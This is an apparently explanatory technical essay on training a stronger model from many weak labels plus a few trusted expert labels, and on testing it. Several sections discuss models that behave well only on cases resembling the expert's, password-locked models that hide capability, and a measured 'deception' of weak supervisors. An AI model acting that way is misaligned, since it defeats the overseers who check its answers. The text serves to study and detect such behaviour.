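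Adjudication works best when a mistake is hard to notice but easy to confirm. If one expert thinks a program is safe and another finds an input that makes it leak a password, the adjudicator can check by running the program on that input. On a question of judgement, such as which of two legal arguments is stronger, the adjudicator may have no better grounds for a decision than the first two experts, so the decision counts for little more than a third vote.

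Writing out reasons also takes time, which is worthwhile if it saves more time later. If an expert needs ten extra minutes to explain an answer, and a checker can then verify it in ten minutes instead of solving the problem in thirty, the explanation saves ten minutes overall. But a checker who reads a persuasive explanation first may accept its mistake. A reasonable compromise is to have two experts answer independently and ask them for full reasons only if they disagree. Two experts who are each right 85% of the time would disagree in about a quarter of cases.

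Explanations can also reveal errors without a second expert. Zhai and colleagues compared each written solution with the listed answer, because if the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Explanations may also be worth paying for if the developer plans to train on them, as in the experiments with worked solutions described earlier. Somebody then has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues list, ten concern the written solution and only four concern the answer.

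### Questions without a settled answer

Adding more experts doesn't always produce agreement. The experts in Google's advertisement study disagreed on some ads, and FutureHouse's audit classified about a fifth of the answers as matters of interpretation. The developer should first find out why the experts disagree, because some disagreements are easy to resolve. If the question leaves out a necessary fact, the developer can add it. For example, experts who imagine different attackers may disagree about "Is this program safe?", but "Can a user without a password read this file?" has a definite answer. If the experts lack the specialised knowledge they need, the developer should send the case to somebody who has it.

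Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions as uncertain, and for each one they noted the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. Some needed an authoritative outside reference or an unusual assumption, and experts still disagreed about others after review.

If the experts still disagree, using the majority vote as a trusted label would teach the student to be confident about an open question. The simplest solution is to leave the case out of training on yes-or-no labels. If the student has to handle such questions in use, the developer can add "experts disagree" as a third possible answer, or have an expert write a reply that explains the disagreement. The developer can also use the split as a target, such as 60% "unsafe" when three out of five experts say so, but five opinions give only a rough estimate of how experts in general would divide.

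Test cases that experts can't agree on should not count as right or wrong, but the developer should report how many there were. If experts can't agree on 40 of 200 hard cases and the student gets 144 of the other 160 right, its score of 90% applies only to those 160, which are probably easier than the 40 left out.

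## Training on a few trusted labels and many weak ones

If a developer simply adds 200 trusted labels to 10,000 weak ones, the trusted labels make up about 2% of the training set and will probably have little effect. Several procedures give the trusted labels more influence or reduce the influence of wrong weak labels. Studies tested these procedures on different tasks, so their scores don't show which is best, but each procedure can fail in a different way.

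### Weak labels first, trusted labels second

In their budget experiments, Mallen and Belrose used the simplest procedure. They trained the student on the weak labels and stopped early, before it learned too many of the supervisor's errors. They then trained it on the trusted labels alone until its score on a few held-out trusted cases stopped improving.

The main danger in the second stage is overfitting. A large model can memorise 200 answers without learning anything that applies to other cases. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018), an image classifier trained on only about 500 correct labels got 63% of new images wrong. That network had no pretraining, so a pretrained student should do better, but its training still needs a good stopping point.

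Finding the best stopping point takes trusted labels away from training. If the developer holds out 50 of the 200 trusted labels and the student gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a small rise or fall between two checks isn't meaningful. The developer can instead split the 200 labels into four groups of 50 and train four copies of the student, each with a different group held out. The developer can then average the four best stopping points and train a final copy on all 200 labels for that long.

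The student can also lose skill on easy cases, because the second stage contains none. Suppose the second stage raises accuracy on hard cases from 60% to 75% but lowers accuracy on easy cases from 100% to 95%. If one case in five is hard, the student gains three points of overall accuracy from the hard cases and loses four from the easy ones. A score on hard cases alone would not show this loss. The developer should therefore also measure accuracy on some easy cases, for which weak labels are good enough, and mix other easy cases into the second stage.

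### One mixed set with heavier trusted labels

Alternatively, the student can train on both kinds of label at once, with each trusted label counting *w* times as much as a weak one:

loss = (sum of weak-label losses + *w* × sum of trusted-label losses) / (number of weak labels + *w* × number of trusted labels)

With 10,000 weak labels and 200 trusted ones, a weight of 50 on each trusted label gives the two sets equal influence. Repeating each trusted example 50 times has much the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated trusted examples when they trained on a million pictures of clothing, and found that this improved the results.

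Equal influence is a natural but arbitrary starting point. In the first section's example, the expert corrected 80 errors and left 720, so a weight of nine is enough for the corrections to balance the remaining errors. With a weight of 50, the corrections count as 4,000 labels against 720.

A high weight also makes the expert's own mistakes more expensive. If the expert is right 85% of the time, 30 of the 200 trusted labels are wrong, and at a weight of 50 they count as much as 1,500 wrong weak labels. The training loss also becomes noisier, because so much of it depends on so few cases:

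effective number of labels = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 10,000 weak labels and 200 trusted ones with a weight of 50, this comes to about 784, although the set contains 10,200 labels.

Overfitting is a problem here too, and it cancels out the extra weight on trusted labels. With the usual classification loss, a label's pull on the student is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student already gives that label. Once the student has memorised a trusted label with a weight of 50 and gives it 99%, the pull is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A single weak label has the same pull when the student gives it 50%. A very high weight may therefore only make the student memorise the trusted labels sooner. It is safer to try several weights, such as 5, 10 and 50, and compare the results on held-out trusted cases.

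### Correcting for the supervisor's error rates

Trusted labels can also show how often the supervisor makes each kind of mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues used this information to change how a model learns from weak labels. They first train a classifier to predict the weak labels, then run it on the trusted examples. Its average predictions for examples of each true class give a table of error rates:

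C(*i*, *j*) = probability that an example of class *i* gets the weak label *j*

A new model then learns to predict the correct answer. On each weakly labelled example, the procedure uses the table to convert the model's answer into a prediction of the weak label, and scores that:

predicted chance of weak label *j* = sum over all classes *i* of (model's probability for *i*) × C(*i*, *j*)

The model can then give the right answer without being penalized for disagreeing with the supervisor when the supervisor makes a typical mistake. Training uses the ordinary loss on trusted examples. If the supervisor has also labelled the trusted cases, the developer can skip the first classifier and count the supervisor's mistakes directly.

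In one test, the weak labels came from a briefly trained image classifier and were right only 40% of the time. The task had ten classes and 50,000 training images. These are the error rates on new images, in percent:

| Trusted labels | Trained on trusted labels only | Trained on all labels, no correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| About 2,500 | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
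| About 5,000 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |

With 500 trusted labels, the correction added only 1.4 points. Training without correction already worked well, probably because the researchers drew each weak label at random from a softened version of the classifier's predictions, which scattered the errors.

The correction assumes that error rates depend only on the true class, which is a bad assumption when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the first section's example are programs, half of them unsafe, and the supervisor's 800 errors fall like this:

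| Programs | Unsafe ones labelled "safe" | Safe ones labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 of 4,000 (0%) | 0 of 4,000 (0%) |
| Hard | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 700 of 5,000 (14%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) |

Now take a group of similar hard programs that are all unsafe, of which the supervisor flags 30%. If *p* is the student's probability that a program in this group is unsafe, the corrected loss pushes *p* towards the value that best explains the flags:

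*p* × (1 − rate of missed unsafe programs) + (1 − *p*) × (rate of false alarms) = 30%

With the rates from easy programs, *p* is 30%, so the student labels the programs safe, as it would without any correction. With the rates from all programs, *p* is still only 33%. With the rates from hard programs, *p* is 100%, which is correct.

The rates from hard programs can also give wrong estimates on easy ones. Suppose 20% of a group of easy programs are unsafe, the supervisor flags exactly those, and the student can't yet tell which they are. The hard rates would give a *p* of 50%, and the student would flag too many programs. The developer therefore needs separate tables for easy and hard cases. From 200 trusted labels on hard programs, about 100 of them unsafe, the developer can estimate the 70% to within about nine points. If the hard programs contained ten kinds of security hole with different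 error rates, each kind would have only about ten unsafe programs, and the margin would be about 28 points.

Even an accurate table for hard cases doesn't help when the reviewer passes every program with a particular hole. The group then has no flags, so the best value of *p* is zero and the student becomes certain that the programs are safe.

### Retraining only the last layer

A student that copies this reviewer may still represent the hole internally. The problem could then lie in how its last layer weighs internal features to produce an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied this in image classifiers. A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but doesn't determine the right answer.

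Their main example is a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. A classifier trained on them got 73.8% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier got 93.7% right on its worst combination. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

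The remedy takes three steps. The developer trains the whole model as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small trusted set in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. For birds, this means equal numbers of all four combinations. The last layer is a simple classifier:

P(waterbird) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of internal features for a picture, **w** and *b* are the values to refit, and σ turns the result into a probability. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting the last layer matches or beats much more complicated methods on standard tests, including some with text. It works significantly better when the examples used for refitting were not in the earlier training, so the expert's cases should be left out of the training on weak labels.

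The closest evidence for language models in the weak-to-strong setting is the linear probe described in the first section. However, Burns and colleagues fitted it with many correct labels rather than a few hundred, and they did not balance those labels against any particular misleading feature.

The method can only reweight features that the model has already learned. In another test, the top half of each image showed a simple digit and the bottom half showed a more complicated object that determined the correct answer. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network got every mismatched image wrong. The right answer could still be recovered from its internal features if the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. The situation is similar when the reviewer always misses a hole, unless the student learned about it in pretraining.

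The developer also has to know which feature is misleading. If the reviewer trusts tidy code, the 200 trusted cases might consist of 50 each of tidy safe, tidy unsafe, untidy safe and untidy unsafe programs. This would not protect against a misleading feature that nobody thought of. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

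One reason may be the penalty on large weights that usually keeps a last layer from overfitting. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty favours features that vary a lot between examples. If the background feature has a variance of 25 and the bird feature a variance of 1, the penalty for the same effect on the answer is 25 times smaller when the layer uses the background.

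They suggest whitening the features first, which means removing the correlations between them and rescaling each to a variance of 1. In simulations where the misleading feature was large and matched the label 90% of the time, whitening greatly improved accuracy on data where that feature matched the label only at random. They also found whitening can improve the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. Whitening needs no labels, so a developer could measure the variances and correlations on all 10,000 cases instead of the 200 with trusted labels.

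### Replacing weak labels where the student knows the answer

Weak labels are unnecessary, and sometimes harmful, on cases that the student can already answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. They let it answer questions from a science dataset with known answers, mark each attempt right or wrong, and train an extra output to predict which it will be. When the predicted chance of being right is above 80%, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, with a slight adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

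new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average label of similar questions

Their student was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and its supervisor a Qwen model with 1.8 billion. The table shows PGR on three question-answering tasks. The third column is for a student that learned to predict its own knowledge but kept all the weak labels:

| Task | Weak labels only | Knowledge prediction, no labels replaced | Full method | Best competing method |
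|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Everyday situations | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The full method did best on every task, though it only barely beat the best competing method on the yes-or-no questions. On the first two tasks, it kept most of its improvement over plain weak labels even when none of those labels were replaced. Training on another dataset with correct answers may explain much of that improvement, which suggests that trusted labels can help even when they come from a different task.

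The method fails when the student is confidently wrong, because it then discards a weak label that might have been right. How often this happens depends on how well the knowledge predictor works on new material. Lang, Huang and Li measured the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the student gets right than to one it gets wrong, where 50% is no better than guessing. When the predictor was trained on the science dataset, this chance was 89% on other science questions but only 48% on grade-school mathematics. Training it on mathematics raised the mathematics figure to 69%.

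A developer can use trusted labels to check whether the predictor works on hard cases. Suppose the student marks 60 of the 200 trusted cases as ones it can answer. If it gets 57 of them right (95%), its answers are much better than those of a supervisor who is right 60% of the time. If it gets only 35 right (about 58%), its answers are no better than the supervisor's, and the developer should keep the weak labels or drop both those labels and the student's answers.

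### What filtering removes

The developer can also drop the weak labels that the supervisor is unsure about. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested this on mathematics problems. The supervisor answered each problem ten times, and the researchers kept only the problems for which its most common answer appeared often enough. They then trained a much larger student on the remaining solutions. Here is the share of competition problems that two students solved, in percent:

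| Minimum agreement among the ten answers | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 22.6 | not reported |

Stricter filters raised the share of correct labels, but beyond some point the students got worse. With the strictest filter, the Llama student did worse than its supervisor, which solved 23.8% of problems. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of hard and unusual problems. As the filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The strictest filters must also have left fewer problems to train on, which may partly explain why the students got worse.

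To recover the discarded hard problems, the researchers had the newly trained student answer them, again ten times each, and kept its consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets. This raised the Llama student's score from 34.4% to 35.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. On grade-school problems, its score rose from 80.3% to 81.5%. Adding back all of the student's answers, instead of only the consistent ones, gave no improvement at any setting.

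The best setting was 70% for one student and 30% for the other, which the researchers found by comparing scores on the test problems. A developer would need trusted labels to make the same choice. An expert could also label some of the discarded cases on which the student is inconsistent too. Training would then combine mostly correct weak labels on easy cases with trusted labels on hard ones, although Shi and colleagues did not test this.

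### When the mix of cases changes

Filtering and selection also change how common each kind of case is in the student's training set. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) show in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that this can matter a great deal. They study data in which a minority group, such as landbirds on water, breaks the usual misleading pattern. The supervisor learns from correct labels on one mixture of cases, then labels a second mixture for the student.

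In their theory, the mixture adds to the error of both models. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, then, up to the same constant,

supervisor's added error = (minority share in the test − minority share in the supervisor's training)²

student's added error = (minority share in the student's training − minority share in the supervisor's training)²

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's training cases, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test cases. The supervisor's added error is then 0.1², or 0.01, and the student's is 0.3², or 0.09. If this part of the error is large enough, the student does worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets.

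Experiments with image classifiers mostly agreed with the theory. Rather surprisingly, when the supervisor had learned from a set with very few minority cases, giving the student a more balanced set reduced its advantage over the supervisor. A supervisor that has rarely seen hard cases labels them badly. Adding many more of them to the weakly labelled set could therefore make things worse, so they are better candidates for trusted labels.

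The remedy proposed by Liu and colleagues uses no trusted labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their weak labels with a different loss:

loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

Here *p* is the student's probability for the weak label, and *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this loss multiplies each label's influence on the student by *p*^*q*. If *q* is 0.5, a label the student considers 81% likely keeps 90% of its influence, while one it considers 1% likely keeps only 10%. The student can therefore keep a confident answer when the weak label contradicts it.

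Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons across four image datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose by a relative 21% on the bird pictures, and by about 4% and 8% on the two other datasets with a clear worst group. The researchers trained only the last layer and did not test language models.

When the supervisor's training was skewed, the selection worked partly by removing minority cases, whose weak labels were the least reliable, so it has the same side effect as Shi and colleagues' filter. A developer who uses either method should exempt the trusted cases from it and train on them with the ordinary loss, so that the student still learns from corrections to which it assigns low probability.

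### Correct answers only on expert-style cases

All of these procedures aim to make the student answer correctly instead of imitating the supervisor. But the student could also learn to do both, answering correctly on cases that look like the expert's and imitating the supervisor on the rest. Counting the labels that each rule contradicts in the first section's example, with a weight of 50 on trusted labels, shows why this is a serious risk:

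| Rule | Weak labels contradicted | Trusted labels contradicted | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer correctly | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Always imitate the supervisor | 0 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Answer correctly only on expert-style cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule fits the training data perfectly. Raising the weight on trusted labels increases the penalty for pure imitation but not for this rule. Training in two stages doesn't rule it out either, because the second stage contains no cases on which the rule fails.

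A student can learn to answer well on the expert's cases and imitate the weak supervisor elsewhere only if it can tell the two kinds of case apart. That is easy if, for example, the expert labelled only short Python functions in a special template while the supervisor labelled whole programs in several languages. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only after a password, which showed how readily a model can learn such a switch. More encouragingly, they also found that training on good demonstrations from one topic restored performance on others. But they restored performance by training only on good demonstrations, while a student given mixed labels also trains on hundreds of wrong weak labels that reward imitating the supervisor.

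Mixing formats and topics makes the switch harder to learn. The developer should put every case in the same template, remove details such as the labeller's name or the date, and draw the expert's cases from many sources. Each language and type of program should appear in both sets in similar proportions. If 30% of the cases in each set are in Python, the fact that a case is in Python gives no clue about who labelled it. This argument is based on how the rules fit the labels, not on an experiment, so it is hard to say how much mixing helps in practice.

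Before training, the developer can check for remaining clues by fitting a small classifier to guess from the case alone whether the expert or the supervisor labelled it. If the classifier succeeds on held-out cases, the student could probably tell the two groups apart too. The test should compare only hard cases, since the expert's cases will be harder than average by design. Difficulty is a less worrying clue than format, because the developer wants a student that answers correctly on all difficult cases.

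The 1,800 hard cases that still have weak labels work against this, because 720 of those labels are wrong and training on them rewards the student for repeating the supervisor's errors. Dropping all 1,800 loses 1,080 correct labels but removes every known error. The remaining labels then fit two rules equally well, answering correctly everywhere and answering correctly only on expert-style cases, and the first rule is simpler. The student could still memorise the 200 trusted answers as exceptions, and no change of format prevents that.

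## Checking behaviour on hard cases that nobody labelled

A student can do well on new cases that resemble those the expert labelled and still imitate the supervisor on everything else. To detect this, the developer has to test the student on hard cases unlike the labelled ones, and compare it with students trained on other trusted labels or without any.

### Four students and one weak set

The comparison of easy, random and hard cases proposed earlier needs three copies of the student. A better version adds a fourth copy with no trusted labels, and the developer spends the same amount on each kind of case instead of buying the same number of labels for each. All four copies train on the same 10,000 weak labels.

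Equal spending buys different numbers of labels. Suppose an expert who charges $111 an hour needs five minutes for an easy case and half an hour for a hard one. In the first section's example, where the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard cases and no easy ones, $11,100 buys the following:

| Cases | Trusted labels | Labels on hard cases | Supervisor errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
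| Random | 600 | 120 | 48 |
| Hard | 200 | 200 | 80 |

Labels on hard cases corrected five times as many errors as the same number of labels on random cases, but only 1.7 times as many for the same money, because the expert labels easy cases quickly. Finding the hard cases also costs money, so random selection is a stronger alternative than the fivefold figure suggests.

The copy with easy labels is a control. If it improves on hard cases as much as the copy with hard labels, the corrections did not cause the improvement. For a fair comparison, all four copies should start from the same model and train for equally long. The trusted labels should have the same total weight in each set, for example 50 per label for the 200 hard cases and about 17 per label for the 600 random ones.

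This experiment costs about $44,000, including 200 more hard labels for testing. A developer who can afford only 200 trusted labels should train just two copies, one with hard labels and one with none. A research group could train all four copies much more cheaply by using a task with known answers and a small model as the supervisor, as Burns and colleagues did. It could then assign prices to the labels without actually paying them, and test on thousands of cases.

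### Leaving out one kind of case

Suppose the hard programs contain ten kinds of security hole. The developer can leave one kind out of every copy's trusted labels, but keep its weak labels in the training set. Here are some hypothetical test results, as the percentage of new hard programs that the student judges correctly:

| What the student learned | Nine labelled kinds | Left-out kind |
|---|---|---|
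| To imitate the supervisor | 60 | 60 |
| The expert's answers, by heart | 60 | 60 |
| To recognise the nine labelled kinds | 85 | 60 |
| To stop imitating the supervisor | 85 | 83 |

A test on the nine labelled kinds alone can't distinguish the last two students.

The result depends on how much the left-out kind resembles the others, so it is better to repeat the test, leaving out a different kind each time. The developer could train ten copies of the student, each without the trusted labels for one kind, and test each copy on the labels it did not see. This uses every trusted label as a test label once and takes no extra expert time. The combined score comes from ten slightly different students, each trained on about 180 trusted labels instead of 200. It may also be misleading if the developer picked those 200 cases because they were unusually uncertain.

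The developer can also check the student without labels by showing it the same program twice, once in the template the expert used and once in a different one. If many answers change, the student's behaviour depends on the format, as we would expect from a student that answers correctly only on expert-style cases. Stable answers are less informative, since the student may be using some other clue, such as the topic.

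### How much a small test can show

If a student gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen test cases right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 50 test labels and a score of 80%, this gives the 11-point margin mentioned earlier, so the student's true accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

To compare two students, the developer should test both on the same cases, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the first student gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right,

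margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose the copy with hard labels gets 80% of 200 cases right and the copy with random labels gets 73%. If *b* is 24 and *c* is 10, the difference is 7 points, give or take 5.6, so the advantage is probably real. If each copy were tested on a different set of 200 cases, the margin would be about 8 points and the difference could easily be chance.

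For rare failures, it is more useful to estimate how high the failure rate could be if the test finds none. A student that fails on a share *f* of cases passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 100 cases, this probability drops to 5% when *f* is about 3%, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In general the limit is about 3/*n*, so it takes 300 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At $55 a label, 3,000 labels would cost $165,000.

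The kind of hard case that was left out needs its own share of the test labels. If only 20 test cases are of that kind and the student gets them all right, it could still be failing on up to 14% of such cases.

None of these margins accounts for wrong test labels, the inflated scores that can come from testing many versions on the same test, or random variation between training runs. Training each copy several times helps with the last of these.

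A developer with a small set of trusted labels is probably right to keep about half of them for testing. In the budget experiments by Mallen and Belrose, accuracy rose by roughly two points each time the number of trusted labels doubled. If that holds here, a developer with 200 labels who keeps 100 for testing instead of 50 loses about one point of accuracy, but the margin of error on a measured accuracy of 80% falls from 11 points to 8. With 2,000 labels, keeping 400 gives a margin of 4 points, and keeping more seems unnecessary unless the developer needs to rule out rare failures.

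### When another goal competes with the labels

A student may pass the hard test and then get worse when it trains on something else. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied which cases get worse. Weak supervisors, mostly versions of GPT-2, labelled which reply was more harmless in each of 4,000 pairs, and larger student models trained on those labels. Some students also trained on 4,000 correct labels for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Others trained with an extra loss term that pushed them further towards the harmful reply whenever they already favoured it.

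The researchers then looked at spoiled answers, meaning test pairs that a student got right without the competing goal and wrong with it. They calculated

deception score = (spoiled answers that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't) / (all spoiled answers)

Here a model "knows" an answer if a copy trained on correct labels gives it a probability of at least 75%. When the students were reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores rose as the ability gap between student and supervisor grew. The pattern was similar when the students trained directly on the supervisor's choices without its probabilities, and with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

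The "deception score" measures where the errors fall, not whether the model intends to deceive. If spoiled answers were scattered at random and 30% of the test pairs were known only to the strong model, the score would be about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor, GPT-2 XL, and found that as the students became more capable, the score grew faster than the share of pairs known only to the strong model. They take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

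A simpler explanation is that on pairs the supervisor doesn't know, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so they do little to keep the student's answers correct, and any competing goal will change those answers first. The extra loss term would add to this effect, because it acts only where the student already favours the harmful reply. Each result also comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without any competing goal, but they acknowledge that wrong weak labels might explain it.

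Whatever the cause, later training can undo a correction on cases where the supervisor won't notice. The developer should therefore run the hard test after the last stage of training, not just after the stage that used the trusted labels. Yang and colleagues found that training only on correct, high-confidence weak labels did not lower the scores. Having the supervisor train a medium-sized model, which then trained the student, lowered them somewhat.

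A small trusted set can't measure this score precisely enough to be useful. If another goal causes ten wrong answers out of 200, and only the strong model knows the right answer in four of those cases, the score is 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.3.

A later study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), proposes a different score, the share of the student's errors on which the student is confident and the supervisor is close to undecided. Across four training procedures and two datasets, this share was most strongly associated with how much the student's own scores varied. The paper suggests using that variation as an early warning, which is attractive because it doesn't require correct answers. But part of the association may come from how the share is defined, since a student with more extreme scores will pass the threshold for a confident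 error more often. By design, the share also doesn't count errors that both models make with confidence. Trusted labels are most needed for these systematic errors, so a low share is not evidence that the labels worked.

### Probes trained on easy cases

The developer might also compare the student's answers with its internal representations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models trained to give wrong answers on cue. They created 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt was meant to answer "true" if the proposed sum was too large by one in its first digit.

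The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' activations, using correct labels for only the easiest quarter of the questions and only "Alice" prompts. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter with "Bob" prompts, where the models' own answers were unreliable. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

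| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on the wrong answers in "Bob" prompts | 0.53 |
| Trained on correct labels for easy "Alice" prompts (best method) | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct labels in "Bob" prompts | 0.86 |
| Trained on correct labels in "Alice" prompts and tested on "Alice" prompts | 0.87 |

The best probe trained on easy cases recovered 75% of the gap between the first and last rows. A developer could run such a probe on unlabelled hard cases and send an expert the ones where the probe's output contradicts the student's answer.

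Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on easy "Alice" prompts, then flagged unusual outputs. It distinguished hard "Bob" prompts from hard "Alice" prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A detector like this might reveal that a student has switched to a different way of answering, even if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

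The knowledge in these models was probably easier to probe than a weakly supervised student's would be. They had trained on correct answers in "Alice" prompts, so the knowledge was recent and already tied to the task, while a student that has seen only weak labels on hard cases has had no such training. The probes also used up to 4,000 labelled examples, far more than the few hundred a developer might have.

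### Conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out

Probes trained on easy labels were much less reliable in a study by Canavan and colleagues. The study tested probes and prompting methods that use either easy labels or no labels, under three conditions that most benchmarks don't include. The easy labels were for very simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

One condition was the presence of a feature more noticeable than the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) had found that methods without labels seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in a model's activations. Canavan and colleagues gave a model a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and added a line in which a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy.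 Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing, even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct.

They also tried unbalanced training data, using sequences of ten computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-trained probe, which did not use those sequences, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Some methods did poorly even on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same team's summary, attributes this to noticeable features such as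 length, although the paper reports that safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths.

The last condition used questions without a right answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions and checked whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. Their measure is 50% when the scores for both are spread identically and approaches 100% when only the mathematics scores vary. Every method that used easy labels or no labels scored below 60%. One prompting method classified all the liberal opinions as correct.

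Combining easy labels with label-free training, or averaging many probes, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned students or weak-to-strong training, so a student with trusted hard labels might do better. But all three conditions are easy to add to a hard test. If the test uses programs, the developer could include unsafe programs with a comment saying a security team has approved them, and programs whose safety depends on facts the prompt doesn't give.

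If 1% of programs are unsafe, a random test of 200 will contain about two, and a student that calls everything safe will score 99%. It is better to test on, say, 100 unsafe and 100 safe programs and report the two results separately. A student that catches 90% of the unsafe programs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would look good on that test, but in ordinary use, where 1% of programs are unsafe, only about 15% of the programs it flagged would be unsafe.

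### What labels on the target task add

Comparing a probe trained on easy labels with one trained on correct labels for the target task gives a rough estimate of how much the target-task labels help. For the quirky models, the probe trained on target-task labels had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.79 for the one trained on easy labels, a difference of about 0.07. The two probes also differed in type and layer, so this isn't a clean comparison. An ordinary probe trained on easy labels recovered only 68% of the gap, which would put the difference nearer 0.10.

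On the command sequences, a method without labels reached 0.75 with the smaller Llama on balanced data, compared with 0.67 for the probe trained on easy examples. If training on correct labels for this task would do at least as well as the method without labels, it would improve on the easy-trained probe by at least 0.08 for this model.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference. With about 2,000 training examples, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own labels produced 91% to 99% of the improvement that correct labels did. With about 30,000 examples, the advantage of correct labels grew. The researchers also warn that such techniques may fail where people hold wrong beliefs that are consistent and noticeable. A supervisor's systematic errors fit that description.

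All these estimates compare large sets of labels, so a few hundred trusted labels might remove only part of the difference. These experiments also did not give the model thousands of weak labels first, as the four-student test would.

### Cases that experts can't judge

Every test so far needs someone who knows the right answer. If that person is an expert, a student that only predicts the expert's verdicts will pass, which is the limitation described in the vault example.

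Developers can check a student slightly beyond the limit of expert judgement by using cases whose answers they know some other way. An engineer could hide security holes in programs, give the programs to experts who don't know about the holes, and keep those that the experts pass as safe. A student that finds these holes is doing better than the experts. Old programs in which somebody discovered a hole years after an expert review would also work, provided the student's pretraining data did not mention the discovery.

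Such cases cover only gaps that somebody planned or eventually found. Nobody can write a test case for a gap that no person would recognise, so a student could pass every test in this section and still fail on all gaps of that kind.
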